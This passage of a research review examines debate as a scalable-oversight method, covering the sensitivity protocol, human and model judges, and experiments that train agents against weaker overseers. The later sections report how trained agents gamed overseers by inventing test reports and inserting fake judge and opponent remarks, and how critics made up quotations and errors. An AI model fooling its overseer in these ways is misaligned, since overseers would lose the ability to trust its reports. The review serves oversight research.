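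*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a proposer claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong. A critic that doesn't know which entries are wrong can pick one at random and have a 26% chance of finding an error. If the proposer had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong entry would overturn the claim, and a random pick would find it 2% of the time.

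The protocol therefore sets a limit on how sensitive an argument may be. To measure sensitivity, the critic gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of at least zero, such that

$$\sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1$$

for every set *B* of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If ρ is above the limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ and the debate moves to that subclaim. When the conclusion is false, the wrong answers form one of the sets *B*, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

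With *d* levels of subclaims, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For the 66 papers, ρ is just under 4. If there were three levels, each debate would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 191 debates would raise that to at least 95%. Each debate ends in one human judgment, so this would take 191 judgments, compared with about 970,000 to check everything at the bottom level.

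Honesty is the best strategy for both sides here, whatever the opponent does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. The honest proposer must still be able to solve the subclaims and find an argument with low sensitivity. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions can work with substantially fewer human judgments.

But the protocol doesn't help with the fines. Each halving rests on two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2, and over ten levels ρ^*d* is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the critic can't tell which half contains the error, debate requires about as many checks as going through every fine.

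### When the overseer is wrong

These protocols narrow a dispute to a question the overseer can judge, so they depend on the overseer judging it correctly. Voting removes random mistakes but not systematic ones, as with repeated verdicts from a model. Suppose the librarian misjudges only 1% of fines, but always those for books due on public holidays. A dishonest debater that learns this can steer every debate to a holiday fine.

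A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests letting the critic replace the overseer's answers with any others on a limited share of questions, ε. The critic must choose a rule that determines which questions these are. With debaters of unlimited ability, the proposer wins exactly when its argument survives any errors on a share ε of the questions.

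It is hard to decide which questions the share should refer to. An overseer may rarely err on ordinary questions but often err on the strange ones that trained debaters learn to reach, so a low error rate on ordinary work doesn't make the debate safe. Someone also has to choose ε without knowing the ground truth. A reply to the post suggests paying experts to spend more time on some of the questions, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then reducing it slightly.

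Human judges have weaknesses that debaters could exploit. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one detective debate and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the reader's judgment. They applied these styles equally often to the right and the wrong side. The styles moved choices towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

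Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that had changed at least one language-model judge's verdict. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only one side used them in each debate, and the effects might partly cancel if both sides did.

### What this means for a weak agent

If each fine takes five seconds to check, the librarian can check all 1,024 in about 85 minutes. With the halving method, she follows ten short rounds and checks one fine. That saves more than an hour, but she could have reached the same verdict alone.

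Debate can make the verdict worse if it replaces a full check. Suppose a weak critic picks the correct half 90% of the time, independently in each round. It will reach the faulty step in only 35% of debates. In the rest, the librarian sees a correct step and approves a wrong total, an error she would have caught by checking every fine.

A copy of the agent makes an equally strong critic, but it may share the agent's mistakes, such as misreading the same smudged record. If the library chooses a stronger critic from another developer, it could also consider using that model as the overseer.

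*When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends two checks before using debate to label rewards for a new kind of work. The first is whether the critic is better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second is whether the overseer verifies the critic's claims or merely accepts them. A critic no more capable than a weak agent will often fail the first check.

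## Whether debate gives better verdicts on finished answers

To find out whether debate would help with its notice program, the library could take 100 old patches it already knows to be good or bad. One overseer would judge them alone, and a similar overseer would judge them after a debate. Most experiments on debate take roughly this form, with finished answers and no model trained on the verdicts. The results vary widely, partly because the experiments compare debate with different things.

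### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the overseer has | What a gain for debate would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | the question, often with the possible answers | the debaters supplied something the overseer didn't know or work out |
| Direct oversight | the task and the agent's answer | the arguments helped more than just reading the work |
| Assigned consultancy | one system's case for an answer that is wrong half the time | debate is safer than an adviser who argues for the wrong side half the time |
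| Open consultancy | the agent's answer and the agent's own defence of it | an opponent added something useful |

Suppose the overseer gives the correct verdict on 80 of the 100 patches after reading only the patch, on 70 after also reading the agent's defence (consultancy), and on 80 after a debate. Debate is ten points better than consultancy, but the library would gain nothing over having the overseer read only the patch, because the critic only offset the misleading effect of the agent's defence.

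### Early experiments and the hidden text

Parrish and colleagues tested debate in 2022 with people in every role. The judges read one or two rounds of argument, then answered multiple-choice questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset. According to Kenton and colleagues (2024), neither one round nor two significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read the text but the judges could not. Debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but did not help when GPT-4 argued instead. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models helped both human and model judges, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In a few of their tests, the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information, and debate was no better than letting the judge answer alone.

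Hiding the text from the overseer favours debate because the overseer starts with almost no information. Suppose there are 100 questions about a long story, each with two possible answers and one short passage that settles it. An overseer that cannot see the story has to guess and gets about 50 right. If the honest debater quotes the decisive passage for 60 of the questions, the overseer gets those and half of the other 40 right, for a total of 80. If the overseer can instead read the story and finds 70 of the passages itself, it gets 85 right without debate. Debate can then help only with the 30 questions whose passages it missed, and the debaters may well struggle to find those passages too.

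In debates about an article hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues also limited lying by giving debaters and judges a tool that confirmed whether a quoted passage appeared in the article. A dishonest debater could still quote selectively, but the judge would find out if they made up a passage.

### What remains when the overseer sees everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gains depended on the hidden text. They drew 128 questions from each of nine collections and had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides, while four models of varying strength judged. Three collections came with an article that only the debaters saw. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

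Debate beat assigned consultancy in all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues think assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Debate compared less favourably with a judge answering alone. The last column of the table covers the text-only questions.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
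| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Debate looked good where the article was hidden from the judges, but every judge did better still when it could read the article. The weakest judge may have been unable to follow the arguments, while the strongest already had as much knowledge as the debaters. These models are old, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that they had little training in judging debates, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly.

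The same study compared debate with open consultancy. Judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, these two effects roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy was about equal. Rejecting more wrong answers is still a point in favour of debate in training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

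Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether honesty helps debaters win. To measure this, Kenton and colleagues gave each of five debaters two Elo ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. All five rated higher when defending the right answer. When nothing was hidden from the judge, however, this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive, as it should if debate is to keep working with stronger agents.

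### A critic that reads the same work

Experiments can put an overseer at a disadvantage without hiding a text from it. Sudhir and colleagues (2025) made access to tools unequal. Elasky and colleagues let the overseer see the whole problem and the whole answer, but made it a less capable model than the agent. Their setup is closer to the library's situation once the reviewer has opened all the files.

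The experiments used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The proposer and the critic ran on the same model. In a full debate, each made two speeches, written simultaneously so that neither could see the other's speech from the same round.

The overseer judged the same answers under four conditions: direct oversight, open consultancy, the answer with the critic's opening statement, and the full debate. The table gives the change in macro-F1 in points, where one point is 0.01.

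| Agent and critic | Overseer | Task | One critique compared with direct oversight | Full debate compared with open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | −0.2 |

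Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the overseer, the first pair's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues put debate's benefit at 7 to 16 points. For the gpt-oss and small Qwen pairs, the data make a gain of more than about three to five points unlikely.

The comparison with direct oversight matters more to anyone deciding whether to add a critic, and debate also did better than direct oversight in three pairs. So debate's advantage over consultancy in those pairs didn't come only from the critic repairing damage done by the agent's defence.

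The critique corrected different mistakes in different overseers. After reading it, the lenient Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash approved 35 and 20.5 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, respectively. The overly strict Opus 4.5 approved 33 points more of the right answers, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. Its macro-F1 rose by 14 points, but that gain may not be worth the extra false acceptances if its verdicts are used to train an agent.

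The faulty tests in BigCodeBench made debate look much worse than it was. In Elasky and colleagues' earlier experiments using those tests, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% under direct oversight. In one task, a date range included both its first and last day, so January 1 to January 10 was ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge rightly approved them. The programs failed the test, so the approvals counted as errors.

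### Two conditions for a gain

In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the overseer at judging answers, and the overseer checked the critic's claims. To compare the two, Elasky and colleagues scored the critic's agreement or disagreement as a verdict and compared that score with the overseer's under direct oversight. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairs that gained, slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair, and only 0.7 points higher in the small Qwen pair.

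The difference in solving ability did not predict how much debate helped. The difference was almost the same in the gpt-oss pair as in the large Qwen pair, but debate helped the Qwen pair a great deal and the gpt-oss pair hardly at all.

If a critic says a program fails on an empty list, the overseer can trace the program on that input or simply accept the claim. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the overseer had worked anything out for itself. In the pairs that gained, it had done so at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. The rate fell from 67% under direct oversight to 16% after a single critique in the gpt-oss pair, and from 61% to 25% in the small Qwen pair.

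In those two pairs, the overseers stopped checking, but their scores did not get noticeably worse, presumably because the critic's opinion was about as reliable as their own. With a less reliable critic, an overseer that deferred to it would probably do worse than one working alone.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so the results don't show what happens when only one holds. Two of the three successful pairs worked on the puzzles, which were much harder for the models than the code, so a wider gap in general capability may explain part of the difference.

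If the critic is the better judge, the overseer may add little accuracy. In the three pairs that gained, the overseer's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the library would have done about as well by taking the critic's agreement or disagreement as the verdict. The best reason to keep the weaker overseer is trust, for instance if it is an older model with a known record or a person who has to answer for the result. That reason holds only if the overseer actually checks the critic's claims.

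### One critique or a full debate

In the three pairs that gained, the full debate and the single critique led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the answers, so the later speeches rarely changed the verdict. Kenton and colleagues, using different models and different rules, also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

This does not refute the theory that later rounds narrow the dispute, because the answers were short enough for the critic to name a specific fault at once, and nobody had trained these models to use a second round well. But for judging a finished answer to a single problem, the evidence favours the shorter procedure of an answer, one critique and a verdict.

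Debate's benefit doesn't come simply from giving the overseer more to read. Elasky and colleagues also tried two independent consultants, each defending its own answer to the same programming problem. Using two consultants instead of one changed the large Qwen pair's score by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and lowered the small Qwen pair's score by 5.6 points.

Some of the benefit came from poor instructions to the overseer. The original prompt instructed the overseer, Qwen3.5-35B, to distrust the agent's defence and work through an example of its own. Elasky and colleagues looked at a sample of debates where the overseer had wrongly overruled both debaters, and noticed that it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. When they removed the sceptical instructions, its macro-F1 under direct oversight rose from 0.66 to 0.75, while its score with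 a critique stayed at 0.85. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score under direct oversight from 0.79 to 0.72. Testing a few prompts on the chosen overseer is therefore worthwhile before adding a critic.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Language models may be poor stand-ins for human overseers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both as overseers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

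Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of at most 100 words each. People without expertise in the topics chose one of two statements, read the debate and chose again, without looking anything up. Others questioned a consultant that the researchers had assigned to one of the statements. Each person's first answer was the baseline.

The study covered 507 people in five conditions, but the main comparison involves only 172 of them.

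| | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Recchia and colleagues saw the same effect when people researched an AI's answer online.

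However, 57.6% is a low score for a choice between two statements. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the result is compatible with random guessing. The starting score was low partly because Carro and colleagues first asked everyone about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and balanced the sample so that about half were wrong. In the debate condition, 45 of the 92 began with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement after reading the debate.

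The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than the headline suggests. The final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The consultant also had to defend whichever statement it was given. Other language models answered about 85% of these questions correctly on their own, so a consultant free to choose its side would probably have defended the truth most of the time. People who believed that consultant might have done better than those who read a debate.

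Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Reading raised accuracy by 11.0 points in the group that then talked to other participants, and by 3.8 points in the group that then talked to two language models. Neither gain was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The discussions added little or nothing to accuracy.

Combining independent verdicts was more useful. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the final figure to 65.3%. A library with three volunteers would therefore do better to collect their votes separately than to have them meet and agree on an answer.

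Rahman and colleagues (2025) had already studied the influence of prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and also found that debate beat consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, people improved less in that study than in the Carro experiment, although participants in the Carro experiment started from a lower score.

Model overseers benefited less consistently from the same kind of debate. With no beliefs built into the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain among five commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

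Much of the difference between people and models probably comes from the information each had before the debate. Few people knew the history of supersonic aviation, so the debate gave them new facts. Those facts were most likely already in the larger models' training data, so for them the debate mainly added a well-written case for the wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues also told some models to start from a false belief, to make them more like the mistaken participants. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. They asked the models both to keep their assigned view and to revise it for good reasons, so these figures may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how it weighed evidence.

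### Letting the agents settle the disagreement

If an overseer is too weak to follow a debate, the agents could try to resolve their disagreement before the overseer sees it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, keeping only those on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the cooperative version, the agents looked for the source of their disagreement, and after each round either could adopt the other's answer. In the debate version, each had to defend its first answer for five rounds. The overseers were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

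| What the overseer has | Overseer right |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| A cooperative exchange | 62.1% |

Debate was about 30 points better than letting the overseer answer alone, but eight points worse than showing it both agents' arguments without any interaction. The first comparison alone would therefore give too favorable a view of debate.

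Jiang and colleagues also compared overseers of different strength, using one of the two pairs of agents, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest overseers, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. The overseers used with the other pair were too similar in ability for this comparison.

However, the cooperative version leaves the overseer with almost nothing to decide. The agents agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and when GPT-4o-mini was the overseer, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the agents agreed on the right answer. Always taking the answer of the stronger agent in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, without discussion or an overseer.

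Agents can also talk each other out of the right answer. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had judged. When only one copy had chosen the right statement, it switched 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% when only one had chosen the wrong statement. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. Jiang and colleagues assume that the agents are honest and follow instructions, which an overseer is supposed to check.

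### When the agent is no better than its overseer

In most of these experiments the agent was more capable than the overseer, so they provide little direct evidence about weakly capable agents. The closest evidence is a rerun in which Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B overseer with Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the agent and critic. They kept the answers, critiques and speeches the same. The table gives macro-F1 under the original prompt.

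| What the overseer reads besides the problem | Weaker overseer (35B) | Equal overseer (122B) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer (direct oversight) | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and the agent's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The better overseer did much better than the weaker one when working alone but no better when it had a critic, so the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A single critique still beat direct oversight by 4.6 points, or 5.7 with the simpler prompt, and both gains are statistically significant.

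So a critic only as capable as the overseer can still help a little. Some of that help may come from the critic's instructions being worded differently from the overseer's, and some from judging the answer a second time. If so, asking the overseer to reread the answer and look for faults might give some of the same improvement without a separate critic.

Other results for equally capable overseers are less encouraging. In Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone, even though it had the same information as the debaters. The study also covered weakly capable agents by having Gemini 1.5 Pro judge one-round debates that included weaker models. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, its accuracy barely depended on how strong they were. When only the debaters had the article, weaker debaters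 led to less accurate verdicts, perhaps because they were worse at finding and presenting the passages the judge needed.

A full debate, then, adds little on finished answers when the agent is weaker than its overseer. An overseer that relies on a critic only as capable as the agent may stop doing checks that it could do better itself. A critique is still worth testing where the critic is better than the overseer at a particular task. For example, a librarian who judges well which members should get a notice may still miss a security hole in a patch to the login page. A critic that can point to the hole would help her even if she judges the rest of the patch better than it does.

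## Whether the overseer holds up when the agent is trained on its verdicts

Suppose the library's language-model overseer passes its test on old patches, and the library then wants to train the coding agent on the overseer's verdicts. The test result doesn't show whether this will work, because it measures how often the overseer errs on the patches the agent writes now, and training will shift the agent toward whatever patches the overseer approves more often.

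### How training finds the overseer's errors

Suppose 60% of the agent's patches are right, and the overseer approves 95% of those. Another 39.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the overseer approves 10% of them. The remaining 0.1% are wrong but end with an invented report that every test passed, which the overseer always believes. A test on 1,000 patches would include about one invented report and would show a respectable false acceptance rate of about 10%.

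A crude model of training multiplies each kind's share by its average reward in every round, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. If kind *i* starts with share *pᵢ* and earns an average reward of *rᵢ*, its share after *n* rounds is

$$p_i(n)=\frac{p_i\,r_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j\,r_j^{\,n}}$$

| Rounds of training | Patches that are right | False acceptance rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
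| 0 | 60% | 10% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 99.8% | over 99% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 78% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 125 | 50% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 150 | 21% | 100% | 0.99 |

The first few rounds of training work as intended, because ordinary mistakes earn little and disappear. The wrong patches that survive are the ones the overseer approves, so its false acceptance rate rises sharply while wrong patches are still too rare to notice. The invented report then spreads, because it earns 1.00 each time and honest work earns 0.95. The average reward never falls, so anyone watching only the reward would see steady progress.

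An agent can fool its overseer without much ability. Inventing a test report is easier than fixing a program, so an overseer that is better than the agent at the task can still accept a made-up report. The agent may also catch up with the overseer as it learns.

### Early attempts to train debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) measured the accuracy of the overseer's verdicts, not of the agent's answers. According to the paper, the only earlier attempt to train models for debate, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, had failed to make the overseer more accurate. The debaters in the 2024 study were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and they argued over questions about short stories. The overseer was a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, and the only parts of a story it could see were the passages the debaters quoted.

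Debate training raised the overseer's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same overseer did not improve its accuracy, although the consultant became more persuasive. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. Averaged over training, the overseer was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two cases written independently.

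Arnesen and colleagues also tested the trained models with a second overseer, GPT-4o. The correlation between how well models did with the two overseers was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned, in part, what persuades one particular overseer. Over training, the debaters' quoting of the story almost doubled, while the consultants quoted it less.

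But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training against an overseer improves the answers an agent chooses itself.

### Training on mathematics with a weaker overseer

In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues directly tested whether an overseer remains reliable when an agent is trained on its verdicts. The agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the overseer was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers trained the agent on half of the problems and kept the other half for validation, using them only to measure progress.

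They compared three ways of training the agent. In the baseline, ordinary RLAIF, the overseer read the agent's solution and its votes set the reward. In debate, a critic first added a short objection, and the overseer voted after reading both. The critic was the same model as the agent with a different prompt, and training updated it in both roles. In the third, RLVR, an answer key replaced the overseer, which gives a rough ceiling for what the agent could learn. The key affected training only in RLVR.

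| Arrangement | Peak accuracy on validation problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.6% | accuracy fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | accuracy held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | accuracy levelled off |

To express debate's benefit as performance gap recovered, Kenton and colleagues put the baseline in the place of the weak supervisor and the answer key in the place of the ceiling:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%$$

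The percentage sounds more impressive than the 2.1-point gain it represents, but it is less certain because the ceiling comes from a single run. The other figures pool three baseline runs and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if the ceiling were one point lower, and 37% if it were one point higher. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak beats the baseline's, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

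The baseline's later decline matters more than the difference between the peaks. To stop training at 72.6%, a developer would need an answer key to see that accuracy had peaked, and could then use that key as the reward instead of the overseer's verdicts. Without an answer key, the developer sees only the reward, which kept rising for the baseline while accuracy fell. With debate, the developer could train for too long and lose little accuracy.

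The decline also began while the capability gap was small. The agent started slightly below the overseer's score of about 67%, and the baseline agent peaked only about six points above it. As the agent's accuracy fell, the measured gap narrowed again, but the overseer became easier to fool. So once training has begun, a small gap in measured accuracy is not evidence that the overseer can still judge the agent reliably.

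### What the agent and the critic learned

The baseline agent learned to insert favourable comments into its solutions, written in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The overseer's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The agent assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type it after some of the others, so the right answer is 704. The agent filled much of its solution with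 remarks from an imaginary opponent who could find no flaw and an imaginary judge who agreed. The real overseer repeated the argument and accepted 128.

In debate, the agent did not develop these impersonations, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The critic learned to point out steps the agent had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the overseer. In one case, the agent had found the minimum of an expression by assuming a value that no three positive numbers can produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the overseer worked through the algebra and ruled against the agent. The critic also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the votes.

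The prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did. By the end it almost never conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack, because it was rewarded only for rejections. When Kenton and colleagues told the agent to give convincing wrong answers, the reward overrode that instruction too, and training brought the agent back to about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in earlier training.

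Simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. Showing the overseer two solutions and asking it to pick the better one sped up the hacking, because the overseer chose partly for reasons other than correctness. Making the agent write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

A further experiment may explain why hacking spreads so readily. With only a fifth of the training problems, the agent trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the agent trained on the overseer's votes lost less of its reward on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an overseer's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas the mathematics needed differs from problem to problem. A trick learned on a few library patches could therefore work on all of them.

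### Weakening the overseer and adding a rebuttal

To see whether a weaker overseer would need more help, the researchers stopped Flash Lite from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, which left it barely able to solve the problems itself. They trained agents against this overseer using the baseline, debate with one critique, or a longer debate in which the agent answered the critique.

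The longer debate kept the overseer's verdicts most accurate, followed by the single critique and then the baseline. The agents' accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened overseer and a rebuttal produced an agent almost as accurate as training with the normal overseer and one critique. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal didn't help the normal overseer, whose verdicts were already staying accurate.

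The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened overseer, the critic mostly bluffed by making up quotations from the agent's solution or claiming that the agent had misread the problem. It used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the overseer was easy to sway. When the agent was allowed a rebuttal, it also used bold type and capitals, along with accusatory language against the critic. Yet the overseer returned to the mathematical details in its short evaluations, perhaps because two emphatic, contradictory accounts gave it something specific to check.

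### When the critic hacks the overseer

The critic hacks the overseer by persuading it to reject correct answers. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the overseer favoured the wordier side. Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces this behaviour by default. Their results depend on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them.

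Such a limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic can easily explain in 100 words that the new lines in the library's notice program enclose the whole loop, but may need more to show how two changes in different files combine to let an intruder log in.

The overseer can also be hard to convince of the truth. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the agent and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to give the correct verdict reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the overseer to reach that verdict. The researchers suspect that the overseer's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

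Debate also takes more computation. It took longer to reach its peak because stable training required a learning rate (how far each update moves the model) four times lower, and because only half of each batch trained the agent to solve problems.

Critic hacking also appeared in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The agent and critic were a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the problems came from the MATH dataset. The overseer was either Llama 3.1 8B or a stronger model, a second copy of Qwen. The agent's accuracy rose under every arrangement. With the Llama overseer, debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy but lower accuracy than training on an answer key. With the Qwen overseer, all the arrangements led to about the same accuracy. That overseer could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the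 start, so the critic had little to add.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it learned to agree with the agent in its first turn and attack in its last, when the agent could no longer answer. In this version, the weak overseer's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The strong overseer's verdicts deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

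The agent could keep improving while its overseer got worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose a harsh critic brings the overseer down to approving 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Right solutions still score higher on average, so training still favours them, but the signal is weaker and the agent learns more slowly. If the overseer rejected everything, the agent would learn nothing. The invented test report is worse than either, because it scores higher than honest work and training therefore reinforces it.

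This fits the misaligned-critic run in the study by Kenton and colleagues. In that run, the critic fabricated arithmetic errors and the weakened overseer believed them, but the agent reached nearly the same accuracy as with an ordinary critic. So a critic that fabricates errors may do limited damage to the agent's answers as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones. It is an open question whether a model that learns to do this as a critic becomes less honest in its other work, which matters if the same model is both critic and agent.

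The study by Wells and colleagues deserves less weight than the one from Google DeepMind. Its plotted results come from one run per arrangement, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Both studies found that an unconstrained critic learns to exploit a weak overseer. Their results differ on whether debate reduces reward hacking overall, but word limits are only one of the differences between the studies.

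### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute called best-of-*n*. The agent writes *n* answers to the same question, the overseer scores them, and only the highest-scoring one counts. A larger *n* puts more pressure on the overseer, somewhat as longer training would.

The group did not need to draw new samples for each *n*. It generated 50 answers per question and worked out how often each would win. If *k* is an answer's rank among the *N* in the pool, with *N* the best, it wins with probability

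$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The top answer out of 50 has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The critic writes 50 critiques of each answer, and stronger selection instead favours those that lower the overseer's score the most. The researchers could therefore strengthen the agent and the critic separately.

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the agent and the critic, and a much smaller Qwen model was the judge. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Generating the full tree of answers, critiques and rebuttals took over 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question, which is cheap only compared with full training.

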